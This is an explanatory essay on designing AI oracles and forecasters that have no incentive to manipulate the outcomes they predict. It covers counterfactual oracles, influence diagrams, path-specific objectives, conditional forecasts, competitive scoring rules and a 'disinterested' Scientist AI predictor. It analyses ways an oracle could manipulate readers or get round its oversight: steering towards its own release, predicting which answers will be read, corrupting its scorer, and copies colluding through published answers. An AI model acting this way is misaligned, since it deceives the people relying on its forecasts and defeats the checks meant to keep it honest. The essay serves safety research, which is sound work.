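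## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

A sealed forecast responds to the bank's condition and gives the forecaster nothing to gain by influencing the bank, but nobody can use it. A counterfactual oracle is a question-answering system whose operators seal a few of its answers at random, score it only on those, and read the rest. Because the system doesn't know which answers they will seal, it does best to answer every question as if nobody will read the answer.

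*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed the design for an oracle far more dangerous than a bank forecaster. The paper assumes that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead to its release, and that release would bring it the highest possible reward. If the operators always switched the oracle off before anyone saw its answer, it would have no reason to give an answer that would lead to its release, but also no reason to give a useful one.

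### The procedure

1. The operators submit a question, and a biased coin selects one of two modes. Unread mode has a small probability.
2. The oracle answers without observing the coin.
3. In read mode, the operators set the score to zero and end the episode. Only then does anyone read the answer.
4. In unread mode, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

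Let $I$ be 1 in unread mode and 0 in read mode, and let $S$ be a strictly proper scoring rule. The oracle receives $I \cdot S(q, Y)$ for a report of $q$ and an outcome of $Y$, so its expected score is

$$P(I=1)\;\mathbb{E}[S(q,Y) \mid I=1].$$

In unread mode the report cannot affect the outcome, so the usual argument for honesty applies again. The best report is the probability of the outcome given that nobody reads the report.

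Suppose the bank's forecaster works under this procedure and its reports go unread one week in ten. Its expected score is

$$0.1 \times \left[-(q-0.2)^2 - 0.16\right],$$

which is highest at a report of 0.2. A report of 1, the best choice when the scorer grades published forecasts, would lower the expected score from −0.016 to −0.08. If the forecaster can read an exact balance sheet, with risks of 0.1 for a sound bank and 0.3 for a weak one, it reports those risks. It therefore still responds to the bank's condition, as its readers want.

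### One diagram for each mode

Everitt and colleagues (2019) analyse the procedure with two diagrams. The diagram of an ordinary question-answering system has an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and arrows from both to the reward. In read mode the reward is always zero, so they cut the arrows into it. The answer still affects the world, but the system gains nothing from any state of the world. In unread mode they keep the arrows into the reward and cut the arrow from the answer to the world, so the system would gain from controlling the world but cannot affect it. The state of the world therefore has no instrumental control incentive in either mode.

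The read-mode diagram also has no path from the report to the score. In that mode, a report of 0.9 is as good for the forecaster as one of 0.2, so it has no incentive to be accurate, even though read-mode reports are the only ones anyone reads. Published reports are accurate about the unread case only because the forecaster cannot see the coin and so has to use one policy for both modes. Any report other than 0.2 would lower its expected score in unread mode.

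If the forecaster could see the coin, it would report 0.2 in unread weeks and could report anything in the others. Its best expected score would still be −0.016, and failure would still have no instrumental control incentive. Hiding the coin therefore protects the quality of the published answers, while the sealed reports and the fixed score remove the incentive to control the outcome.

### One diagram with the coin in it

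To represent a single policy that serves both modes, we can add the coin to the bank's graph:

report → run → failure → score, together with report → score, coin → run and coin → score.

The coin affects the run because depositors can react only to a report they see. It affects the score because it determines whether the scorer grades the report or records a zero. There is no arrow from the coin to the report.

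The diagram still contains the path report → run → failure → score, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on both the run and the failure. This result is correct for the graph, because the copying model from the proof of the criterion still has the incentive if the coin makes no difference.

The oracle's own model has no such incentive. To check this, let the scorer keep the original report $q$ and let the bank fare as it would have fared after another report $d$:

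- In read mode, the bank may fare differently, but the score is zero either way.
- In unread mode, depositors see neither report, so $Y_d = Y$ and the score is unchanged.

So $S_{Y_d} = S$ under every policy and in every state of chance, where $S$ now denotes the score the forecaster actually receives. The two sides of the inequality in the definition are therefore equal. The same argument applies to the run. With the self-defeating bank, the incentive was absent only because the best report was exactly 0.5. Here it is absent however fragile the bank is and however the depositors react.

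The reason is that some of the arrows matter only in one mode. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, study independence that holds only when certain variables have particular values. In the simplest case, $X$ and $Y$ are independent in a context $c$ if

$$P(x \mid y, c) = P(x \mid c)$$

for every $x$ and every $y$ that can occur in that context. They call an arrow vacuous in a context if the variable at its tail makes no difference there to the variable at its head, given the other parents. Their test deletes the vacuous arrows and then checks for d-separation in what is left, and they prove that every independence it finds is genuine. The idea is older in work on decisions: according to *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011), it entered the literature on influence diagrams in 1993.

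For the oracle, deleting the vacuous arrows gives the two diagrams of Everitt and colleagues:

| Arrow | Read mode | Unread mode |
|---|---|---|
| report → run | stays | vacuous |
| run → failure | stays | stays |
| failure → score | vacuous | stays |
| report → score | vacuous | stays |

At least one of the three arrows on the path through the bank is missing in each mode. The ordinary path criterion cannot account for this, because a graph has an arrow wherever one variable affects another in at least one context. An analyst therefore has to look at the functions.

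Checking each mode separately is valid only if the report cannot affect the mode. Suppose a clerk publishes any sealed report above 0.5 because it alarms him, and the operators then treat it as a read report and score it zero. Zero is the best possible Brier score, so the forecaster would report more than 0.5 every week. It would have an incentive to get its report published, along the path report → mode → score. If every read report scored −1 instead, the forecaster would try to keep its reports unread.

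*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* avoids the problem of contexts by drawing the world twice. People read the answer in only one copy, and the score depends only on the other. The report then has no path to the score through the bank in either copy, so the ordinary criterion gives the right result. This twin diagram describes the goal of the procedure, and the coin provides real cases to score. Because the coin is independent of everything else that affects the bank, the expected score under the coin is the expected score in the twin diagram multiplied by the probability of unread mode. The same policies are therefore optimal in both.

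### Accuracy after publication

In nine weeks out of ten, depositors read the report of 0.2, and the bank's true risk rises to 0.35. The report is too low in those weeks because 0.2 is the risk when nobody reads it.

| Report | Value | Failure probability after publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best when the scorer grades published reports | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Self-consistent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
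| Counterfactual oracle's | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Of the three published reports, the oracle's is the least accurate and does the least damage to the bank. Its error equals the effect of publication on the risk, so its answers are least accurate where an ordinary forecaster would have the most influence. Random sealing does not remove the effect of an oracle's advice on the outcome, which *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists among the fundamental issues with oracle predictions.

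Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the loss of accuracy with a small neural network that predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the prediction, the profits range from 0 to 25. If investors read it, a company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if investors read a forecast of 6. The self-consistent forecast for that company, which would be correct when read, is 10.5. The network learns only from unread episodes, and its error falls to zero on unread predictions but not on read ones. By the paper's formula, the mean squared error on read predictions should settle at about 19. The experiment provides no evidence about manipulation, because the network trained only on profits that its predictions had not affected.

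For some purposes, the unread risk is the more useful number. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle to identify future risks want its predictions to be self-defeating. For the regulator who arranges a rescue with probability equal to the report, the unread risk is 0.9 if there is no rescue without a report. A counterfactual oracle reports 0.9, so the regulator arranges a rescue with probability 0.9 and the bank fails with probability 0.18. A forecaster scored on its published reports would report 0.5, and the bank would fail half the time.

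Readers also have to know what "unread" means. Depositors who expect a forecast every Monday can infer something from its absence. Suppose that they run one time in ten when no forecast appears. The unread risk is then 0.275, and the oracle reports this figure. Its answer describes a week in which the operators withheld a forecast, which may differ from a week in which no forecaster existed.

A coarser question may lose less. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer when the oracle stays silent is also the best when people hear its answers. Suppose that the forecaster can say only "yes" or "no" to whether the bank will fail, and depositors treat "yes" as a report of 1 and "no" as a report of 0. If nobody reads the answer, "no" is right with probability 0.8. If depositors read it, "no" is still right with probability 0.8, but "yes" is right with probability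 0.95, so the question is not top answer preserving. If a run led to failure with probability only 0.7, "no" would be the better answer in both cases, and an ordinary forecaster would give the same answer as the counterfactual oracle.

### The cost of unread weeks

Each unread week deprives the depositors of a forecast, so operators will want few of them. The best report is 0.2 at any positive probability of unread mode, but a low probability makes learning slow. If one report in a hundred goes unread, a weekly forecaster is graded about once every two years, while a system that answers thousands of questions a day is still graded many times a day. Paul Christiano's blog post *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* discusses a closely related design, in which people label a small random sample of a system's cases and train the system on them. He expects the full procedure to be more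 than most applications need, but values it as a relatively cheap method that would work even in extreme cases.

Grading the published reports too, even at a small weight, distorts the answer. Operators may want to do this to speed up learning, since those outcomes arrive anyway. If the report goes unread one week in ten, and a published report counts a tenth as much as an unread one, the bank's best report falls from 0.2 to about 0.08. If both count equally, the best report is 1.

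### Questions that need an answer every time

Operators will not want to seal the forecast on an urgent question, such as whether a dam will burst. But if they exempt urgent questions from the coin, the score no longer constrains the answers to them. Suppose that the forecaster reads the balance sheet and the operators always publish its reports on weak banks. Every report on a weak bank then scores zero, so an optimal forecaster can report any probability for the banks that matter most. If the forecaster cannot see the balance sheet, it will report 0.1 for every bank, because it is scored only on sound ones.

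A very small chance of sealing an urgent report would restore the incentive in theory, but the operators would have to accept going without the warning whenever the random draw sealed the report. They could also train the system on less urgent questions and rely on it to answer urgent ones in the same way, but this would depend on how the system generalises, and the scoring would no longer ensure it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* instead places the unread case only in the system's model of the world, and treats real unread episodes as exploration, meaning actions that a learner takes to gather data.

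Other questions are unsuitable because their answers can be graded only if somebody acts on them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The scorer can grade the answer only if doctors test the treatment when nobody has read the answer. An oracle's plan to save the bank could not be graded either, since nobody would carry out a plan that nobody had read.

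### Guessing the coin

A capable system might work out which mode it is in. To prevent this, Christiano proposes deciding which cases to label only after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot tell the cases that count towards its training from the others. It cannot observe a coin toss that happens after it answers, but if the toss is simulated by a poor random number generator whose state it knows, it could still predict the result.

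Partial knowledge of whether its report will be read doesn't change the forecaster's optimal report. Suppose that a clue about the coin, with no bearing on the bank, makes the forecaster 99% sure that people will read its report. The report affects its score only in the remaining 1% of cases, where the risk is still 0.2, so 0.2 remains the only optimal report. However, the expected penalty for reporting any other number shrinks as the forecaster becomes more certain that the report will be read, and disappears at complete certainty. A forecaster with some aim besides its score could then pursue that aim in its published reports without lowering its expected score.

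The operators can look for signs of this by having a program compare the sealed and published reports on similar banks, without showing anyone the sealed ones. If the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, the two sets should have the same distribution. The comparison would expose a forecaster that regularly answers differently when people are reading, but it would probably miss one that did so once in ten thousand reports.

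### Other routes to the score

The argument for the merged diagram assumes that a sealed report affects nothing except its own grade. If one sealed report in ten leaks to depositors and the scorer grades it anyway, the predictor again has an instrumental control incentive on the bank's failure. The best report for the original bank is then about 0.19. The distortion depends on the share of sealed reports that leak, so sealing fewer reports does not reduce it.

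A published report can also affect a later week that the scorer grades. If the forecaster optimizes its total score over many weeks, it may use this week's published report to make the bank's future more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke rule this out by ending the episode before anyone reads the answer, which works only if the system optimizes solely for the current episode.

They also assume that the automatic scorer cannot be manipulated. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that a simple scorer would be secure because it only measures the distance between a stored answer and an independently produced label. Alex Turner objected in the comments that the scorer is a physical system, which the oracle's output can affect. On the graph, his objection adds the path report → scorer's state → score. A simple scorer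 is surely harder to corrupt than a human reader, but this path stays open in unread mode, so the coin does not protect against it.

Other forecasters create a route for influence through the bank itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer goes unread, because the first would then predict a world in which people had read the second's answer. Another commenter on the forum post worried that groups building oracles independently would get the same result, and that the oracles would learn from one another's published answers and end up manipulating people. The post's author asked for a specific example.

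The bank can supply one. Suppose that two forecasters have separate coins, that each goes unread one week in ten, and that depositors react to whichever report they can see. When the first report is unread, depositors still see the second with probability 0.9. If both forecasters report $q$, each is accurate about its own unread weeks when

$$q = 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times q,$$

which gives about 0.62. Neither has an instrumental control incentive on the failure, since its own report has no effect in the weeks when the scorer grades it. Yet together they have tripled the forecast and made the bank much more likely to fail.

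The result is worse if the two forecasters are copies of one system and its designers choose the policy with the best average score. That choice affects both reports, so one copy's published report can influence the outcome on which the scorer grades the other. The best shared report is 1, with an expected loss of 0.125 in graded weeks, compared with 0.2 for a report of 0. If both forecasters used the same coin, depositors would see neither report in a graded week and the best report would again be 0.2, but rival firms would have to agree to share the coin.

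## Changing what the score depends on

The operators of a counterfactual oracle must withhold some of its forecasts to obtain outcomes that no forecast has influenced. Operators who want to publish every forecast can instead change what the scorer compares each forecast with. The scorer could use an estimate of the bank's risk, the outcome that would have occurred without publication, or a separate forecast for each way the depositors might react.

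### An estimate instead of the event

Everitt and colleagues propose the first change for a recommender system that may gain by changing its users' opinions. Their redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but those opinions no longer have a path to the reward. The system keeps an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still looks for posts that suit the user.

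For the bank, a separately trained estimator could read the balance sheet and produce its own probability of failure, $e$. The diagram is then

balance sheet → estimate → score ← report, together with balance sheet → report → run → failure.

Let the score be the report's expected Brier score if the bank failed with probability $e$, so that the best report is $e$. The bank's failure then has no path to the score, and the forecaster has no instrumental control incentive on it. With an exact balance sheet and a good estimator, the forecaster reports 0.1 for a sound bank and 0.3 for a weak one, as it would if nobody read its forecasts.

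Everitt and colleagues add the condition that the model has to predict what the original user would click on, ignoring any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the system offered that post alone.

An estimator for the bank can fail this condition because of its training data. Suppose an earlier forecaster published 0.2 for the original bank every week. The bank then failed in 35% of weeks, and an estimator trained on those weeks gives 0.35. The new forecaster publishes 0.35, which raises the risk again, and the next estimator learns the higher failure rate.

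The result is worse if the estimator takes the published report as an input. An accurate estimator then gives $0.2 + 0.75q$, and the forecaster's expected score for each report is the same as when the scorer used the event itself. The best report is again 1, and the bank fails with probability 0.95. But the path from the report to the score now runs through the estimate, and failure still has no path to the score. As with the critic discussed earlier, the graph therefore shows no instrumental control incentive on failure, even though the forecaster behaves as it did when scored on the event.

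Even with a sound estimator, the forecaster may be unnecessary, because an estimate of the bank's risk is already a forecast and the operators could publish it directly. A recommender is still needed alongside a click model, because the click model only scores posts and something else has to find them. The forecaster would also reproduce the estimator's mistakes. If the estimator gave 0.2 for every bank, a forecaster that correctly calculated a weak bank's risk as 0.3 would lose 0.01 by reporting it.

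The forecaster is useful if the estimator gets better information later. Suppose that the forecaster's balance sheet is right nine times in ten, and that an audit after the week ends establishes what the bank's condition was on Monday. The estimator uses the audit to assign a risk of 0.1 or 0.3. The forecaster's best reports are then 0.12 after a good balance sheet and 0.28 after a bad one, and it provides them a week before the estimator could. But the audit must not pick up the effects of the report. If the estimator used the deposits remaining on Friday, it would assign a higher risk after a run, and the forecaster could again influence its score through the run.

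### The outcome under a default report

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this approach. They call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Their examples include political beliefs and the market price of an asset. Designers may not know which beliefs a system should encourage, but they can still remove its incentive to influence beliefs.

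The method builds on path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001. The designer chooses a default action and decides which arrows may carry the effect of the actual action. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried under the default. The system then maximises the effect carried by the permitted arrows. Farquhar and colleagues show that, apart from a constant, this effect equals the utility of the actual action with the delicate variables set to the values they would have under the default action.

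In the bank example, the arrow from report to score may carry the effect, while the arrow from report to run may not. If the default report is $\bar q$, the forecaster receives $S_{Y_{\bar q}}$, the score of its actual report against the outcome that would have followed the default. Writing $f(\bar q)$ for the probability of failure after the default report, the expected score is

$$-(q - f(\bar q))^2 - f(\bar q)\,(1 - f(\bar q)).$$

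The report $q$ appears only in the first term, so the best report is $f(\bar q)$, whose value depends on the default. If the default is no publication, the best report is 0.2, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer.

| Default | Best report | Failure probability after publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| No publication | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Report of 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Report of 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Report of 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

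None of these defaults gives the forecaster an instrumental control incentive on failure, but the choice greatly affects the depositors. Only a default of 0.8 makes the published forecast accurate, and designers would need to know the self-consistent report already to choose it. They could approach it by using each week's best report as the next week's default, which gives 0.2, 0.35, 0.46 and so on. But Farquhar and colleagues advise against a default that depends on the system's current policy, because the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer apply.

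A forecaster with this objective still responds to events it did not cause. Suppose a rumour has started a run before the forecaster reports. The run would have happened under the default too, so the best report is 0.95. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the same behaviour with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to get a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way round for a reward of 1. If the person is already in the river, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

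### Grading an outcome that did not happen

To grade a published report in this way, the scorer needs to know how the bank would have fared without publication.

If depositors did not run, the scorer can use the actual outcome. If they ran and the bank failed, the bank may have been doomed anyway or only fragile. In the original model, about 21% of such banks were doomed. The scorer can therefore assume a 21% chance that the bank would have failed without publication, and average the Brier scores for the two possibilities, weighted by that chance. The best report is then 0.2.

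Small mistakes in this procedure restore the incentive:

- The scorer might take the squared difference between the report and 0.21, instead of averaging the two scores. A run then replaces an uncertain outcome with a nearly fixed target, and the best report rises to about 0.28.
- The scorer might believe that half of the banks that fail after a run were doomed. Each run then raises the average target, and the best report falls to about 0.14.

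Farquhar and colleagues avoid such problems by requiring that the estimated default value not depend on anything downstream of the decision. A scorer that follows this rule can use the balance sheet but not the week's events, so it is back to using the separately trained estimator.

For a single report, the operators could learn by experiment that the default risk is 0.2, using a number of sealed weeks. Over several steps, experiments may not be enough. Suppose this week's report attracts press attention, which next week both brings the forecaster better information and frightens depositors. The designers want to count the first effect and exclude the second. They would need the score from a week in which the forecaster received the information that came with the attention, but depositors behaved as if there had been none. No experiment can set press attention to two values at once. Farquhar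 and colleagues say that one can still calculate such effects in a simulation, or with further assumptions about how the variables would have behaved.

They suggest three ways to estimate the default. The best is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. A simpler one is to apply a rule for how the delicate variable usually changes. The simplest is to freeze the variable at its current value, which is how they interpret the recommender that uses a fixed model of its user's preferences. Freezing may suit preferences that change slowly, but it would be useless for the bank. The bank is open on Monday, so the frozen outcome is survival and the best report is always 0.

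Farquhar and colleagues tested all three in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, where users grow more interested in the topics they see. Each version reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training. Accuracy was similar, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random, because in this simulation any recommendation changes them. Likewise, in the bank example, a published report can still cause a run even when the forecaster has nothing to gain from one.

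### A forecast for each reaction

Under the third change, the score still depends on the real outcome, but the forecaster gives two probabilities of failure instead of one, the first if depositors run and the second if they do not. Climate scientists already publish such conditional forecasts when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

For the original bank the correct answers are 0.95 and 0.2, whatever the forecaster publishes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij call such a target forecast-invariant in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If $F$ is the forecast, $A$ the reaction and $Y$ the outcome, the condition is

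$$P(Y \mid A, do(F)) = P(Y \mid A).$$

Their first theorem concerns all the models that share a given graph. It shows that the following statements are equivalent:

1. Every model has a forecast that is correct for the reactions that can occur after its publication.
2. Every model has a forecast that is correct for all reactions.
3. The target is forecast-invariant in every model.
4. In the graph, the reaction d-separates the forecast from the outcome.

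The fourth statement implies the third by the rules of causal inference. The third implies the second because the fixed conditional probabilities are a correct forecast, and the second implies the first. To show that the first implies the fourth, Boeken and colleagues suppose that some path from forecast to outcome avoids the reaction. They then build a model with two different distributions, P and Q, in which the outcome follows P if the forecast is Q and follows Q otherwise, so no forecast can be correct.

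They illustrate the benefit with a forecast of a Covid wave. Policymakers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always prevents the wave. A high forecast is therefore wrong because no wave occurs, and a low one is wrong because the wave does occur. The conditional forecast "a wave is certain without distancing and impossible with it" is correct.

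Conditioning on the run works for the original bank because depositors react only to the forecast. Suppose instead that half the banks are weak and that, without a run, the risk is 0.3 for weak banks and 0.1 for sound ones. Only depositors at weak banks react to the forecast, running with a probability equal to the stated no-run risk. As the stated risk rises from 0 to 1, weak banks disappear from the group without runs, and the true risk in this group falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In the graph, the run is now a collider between the forecast and the bank's condition, so conditioning on it opens a path between them. The forecaster can close the path by giving separate risks for sound and weak banks, and Boeken and colleagues extend their theorem to forecasts that use such additional information.

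Conditional forecasts are also easier to learn. A system that records how often banks fail will find a rate of 0.95 with a run and 0.2 without one, whatever the past forecasts were, as long as both cases occur. The estimator trained on published weeks arrived at a new number each time. But a reader can't work out the bank's overall risk of failure from these two rates alone. That also requires the probability of a run, which the published numbers can influence.

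### When only one answer gets a grade

Depositors either run or they don't, so the scorer can grade only one of the two answers. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives this as the reason ordinary proper scoring does not produce truthful conditional forecasts.

Suppose that depositors of the original bank run with a probability equal to the stated no-run risk, and that the scorer applies the Brier score to whichever answer turns out to be relevant. An honest forecaster states 0.95 and 0.2, so there is a run one time in five. Its expected loss is

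$$0.2 \times 0.0475 + 0.8 \times 0.16 = 0.1375.$$

If the forecaster instead states a no-run risk of 1, depositors always run. The scorer then grades only the honest answer of 0.95, so the expected loss is 0.0475 and the false answer is never tested. The bank fails with probability 0.95, as it did when the forecaster published a single number.

The forecaster can no longer affect the risk given a run or the risk given no run, but it can still raise its score by choosing whether a run happens. Conditioning therefore makes correct answers possible, but they don't score best. The forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the run, and also on failure, because a path still leads from the report through the run to failure and the score.

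Boeken and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under some ordinary scoring rules, such as the Brier score, a wrong forecast of an easy outcome can score better than a correct forecast of a hard one. For every such rule, some way of reacting to forecasts makes the best-scoring conditional forecast wrong even about the reaction that occurs.

In one of their examples, an event has probability 0.5 under the first option and 0.25 under the second. The reader chooses the second only if the forecaster states at most 0.4 for the first and at least 0.4 for the second. If the forecaster is honest, the reader chooses the first option and the expected loss is 0.25. If the forecaster states 0.4 for both, which is wrong in each case, the reader chooses the second and the expected loss is 0.21. Lying still gives a lower expected loss if the reader chooses at random a third of the time.

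### Scoring rules that change the incentive

One remedy rewards the forecaster according to how good the outcome is for the reader. Boeken and colleagues build on earlier work showing that this makes honesty optimal if the target is forecast-invariant and the reader always takes the action that the forecast favours. They add a small accuracy score so that the forecast for the chosen action must also be correct. This design deliberately gives the forecaster an incentive to control the outcome in the direction that the reader wants. Its assumptions do not hold for depositors who run with some probability. A forecaster rewarded for the bank's survival would falsely state a no-run risk of 0, because this reassurance prevents every run.

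A second remedy grades only inaccuracy. The forecaster gains from a run because it reduces the uncertainty term of the Brier loss, so Boeken and colleagues subtract an estimate of that term. This requires at least two outcomes for each reaction that occurs. If $n$ similar banks receive the same forecast $q$ and a fraction $\hat p$ of them fail, the estimated loss is

$$(\hat p - q)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1}.$$

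This works for a single published risk too. If the report is 0.8 and there are two banks, the estimate is 0.04 if both fail, −0.16 if one fails and 0.64 if neither does. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to zero, which is the report's true inaccuracy. A report of 1 has an average loss of 0.0025, so 0.8 is now the best report. If several reports were self-consistent, the forecaster would gain nothing by choosing one over another, whereas under the Brier score it would gain by choosing one that makes the outcome more certain.

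Failure still has an instrumental control incentive under this rule, because the loss would rise from 0 to 0.36 if the scorer graded 0.8 while depositors read 0. The rule also relies on the outcomes being independent. If the two banks always fail or survive together, the estimated uncertainty is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary Brier loss, and the best report is again 1. This is a serious limitation because bank failures tend to cluster.

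In 2011, Yiling Chen and others proposed a third remedy, which divides each score by the probability of the reaction that occurred. Rare reactions then count as much as common ones, and the forecaster can't improve its average score by changing how often they occur. The method requires every reaction to remain possible after every forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) imposes the same requirement on decision markets, in which traders forecast the results of several actions and the organiser uses their forecasts to choose one. The organiser has to give each action a positive probability of being chosen.

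A bank's depositors make no such commitment, and the scorer would also need to know how likely the depositors were to run. A regulator could randomise its rescues, but it would sometimes have to let a bank fail even though it knew how to save it.

### Two forecasters in competition

*Joint Scoring Rules*, by Rubi Hudson, proposes giving each forecaster its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. Making the outcome more predictable raises every forecaster's accuracy score equally, so it gives none of them an advantage.

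Suppose two forecasters publish conditional forecasts for the bank, and depositors run with a probability equal to the average of the two stated no-run risks. If one forecaster is honest and the other states 1, there is no run with probability 0.4. When there is no run, the dishonest forecaster loses to its rival by 0.64 on average, so its expected score is −0.256. If both state 1, either can gain 0.256 by becoming honest. Honesty is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of forecasts where neither forecaster would gain by changing its forecast alone. In that equilibrium the two scores cancel whatever happens to the bank, so neither forecaster has an instrumental control incentive on the run or the failure.

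The table compares the honest forecast with the false no-run risk of 1 under four rules. In the last column, depositors never run with a probability above 0.99. For the competing forecasters, the loss is relative to an honest rival.

| Rule | Loss if honest | Loss if stating 1 | Loss if stating 1, runs never certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score for the relevant answer | 0.1375 | 0.0475 | 0.055 |
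| Inaccuracy only | 0 | 0 | 0.0064 |
| Brier score divided by the reaction's probability | 0.2075 | 0.0475 | 0.8475 |
| Competition with an honest forecaster | 0 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Grading inaccuracy alone removes the gain from the lie but penalises the lie only if a run is uncertain. Dividing by the reaction's probability fails completely if the forecaster can make a run certain. Competition works in both cases because the honest rival keeps a run from becoming certain.

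Hudson proves that if a decision-maker judges each action by its most favourable forecast, then in every equilibrium they choose the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are honest. Forecasts for the other actions may still be wrong. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for several actions can randomise among only those they are willing to take, so they need not risk a disastrous one. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can give this guarantee.

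In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, neural networks trained without competition became accurate about the actions they induced but less accurate overall. Networks trained with competition kept improving on both measures. Competitive training also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate. Hudson has not tested the method on real data.

The theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same information. Suppose one forecaster knows the bank is weak, with a risk of 0.3 if there is no run, while its rival always states 0.2. Both know the risk after a run is 0.95, so the informed forecaster has an advantage only if there is no run. It does best by stating about 0.297, which slightly discourages a run. The distortion is tiny here, but it shows that even with competition, a forecaster can have an incentive to steer events towards questions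 it knows more about than its rival.

Vague descriptions of the reaction cause a further problem. In Hudson's example of a professor choosing a restaurant, a forecast for each restaurant could still influence which meal the professor orders there. For the bank, "a run" might mean a queue at one branch, with a failure risk of 0.6, or a nationwide withdrawal, with a risk of 0.95. If the stated risk after a run affects which of these happens, it affects the true risk after a run, and the target is no longer forecast-invariant. The forecaster would have to give a separate risk for each kind of run. Hudson shows that even a very long list of actions is manageable, because the decision-maker can repeatedly halve it and ask for forecasts about the two halves. A thousand actions would take about ten such comparisons.

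## Training that never sees the effects of its predictions

A redesigned score removes the incentive to influence the bank only if the published report affects nothing that the score depends on. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to stop grading predictions on what happens after their release. Under their proposal, training uses only existing records, and a prediction's later effects never change the system or influence whether its developers keep it.

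The predictor is the central part of the Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero. It starts from a prior $P_0$, a broad distribution over causal models of the world, and a fixed dataset $D_n$ of $n$ observations. Its target is the posterior

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n),$$

which holds the probabilities that follow from updating the prior on the data by Bayes' rule. The dataset keeps claims apart from facts. If a newspaper wrote that a bank was insolvent, the entry records only that the newspaper wrote it, and the predictor has to infer whether the claim was true.

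### What may shape the predictor

Training is consequence-invariant if no update or selection depends on the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying the system's predictions. This requirement covers the training objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice among checkpoints, which are versions of the network saved during training.

Choosing between checkpoints can reward influence even when the training updates do not. Suppose developers train two versions on old records, and one publishes the self-consistent 0.8 for the original bank while the other publishes 1. The developers test both on similar banks for a year and keep the one with the better Brier score. They will probably keep the version that reports 1, since its expected loss is 0.05 instead of 0.16. Choosing by simulated accuracy would have the same result, because a report of 1 also scores better in an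 accurate simulation of the depositors. The developers can still choose a checkpoint by how well it fits the fixed dataset.

The objective, $J$, is zero if the predictor's answers equal the posterior and positive otherwise. Unlike the Brier score, it has no term for uncertainty. If the posterior probability of an event is 0.5, an answer of 0.5 adds nothing to $J$, even though the event is very uncertain.

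### One training run as a diagram

Bengio and colleagues do not draw an influence diagram, but we can draw one that fits their requirements. Let the decision be the trained predictor, with all the answers it would give, and let the utility be the training score, $-J$. For the bank, the graph is

depositors' habits → dataset → training score ← predictor → published report → run → failure,

together with dataset → predictor and depositors' habits → run.

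The predictor affects the bank's failure, but no directed path leads from the failure to the training score. By the path criterion, the diagram therefore admits no instrumental control incentive on the run or the failure, however strongly depositors react. It admits a response incentive on the depositors' habits, through the dataset. Predicting fixed past data also gave a response incentive without an instrumental control incentive, but here the operators can also publish forecasts of new events.

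The result depends on two arrows being absent from the diagram. The first would run from failure to training score, and it is absent because later outcomes don't count towards training. The year-long comparison of checkpoints would add this arrow. The second would run from the published report to the dataset, and it is absent because the data come before the report. Bengio and colleagues define a causal model so that a deployed prediction cannot cause anything in the dataset the predictor was trained on.

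### Questions about the system's own report

A predictor that ignored the publication of its predictions would underestimate the risk to the bank, as the counterfactual oracle does. Bengio and colleagues therefore include released predictions as variables in the predictor's model of the world, and let users set these variables by intervention when they ask a question. For example, a user can ask for the probability that the bank fails given do(report = 0.8).

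Observing a report of 0.8 could also be evidence of a weak balance sheet, but setting the report to 0.8 by intervention changes only what the predictor expects to happen afterwards.

If the predictor knows how depositors react, it gives these answers for the original bank:

| Report in the question | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

Suppose that the objective is the squared distance from the posterior. An answer of $a$ to the question about a report of $q$ then has a loss of

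$$(a - 0.2 - 0.75q)^2.$$

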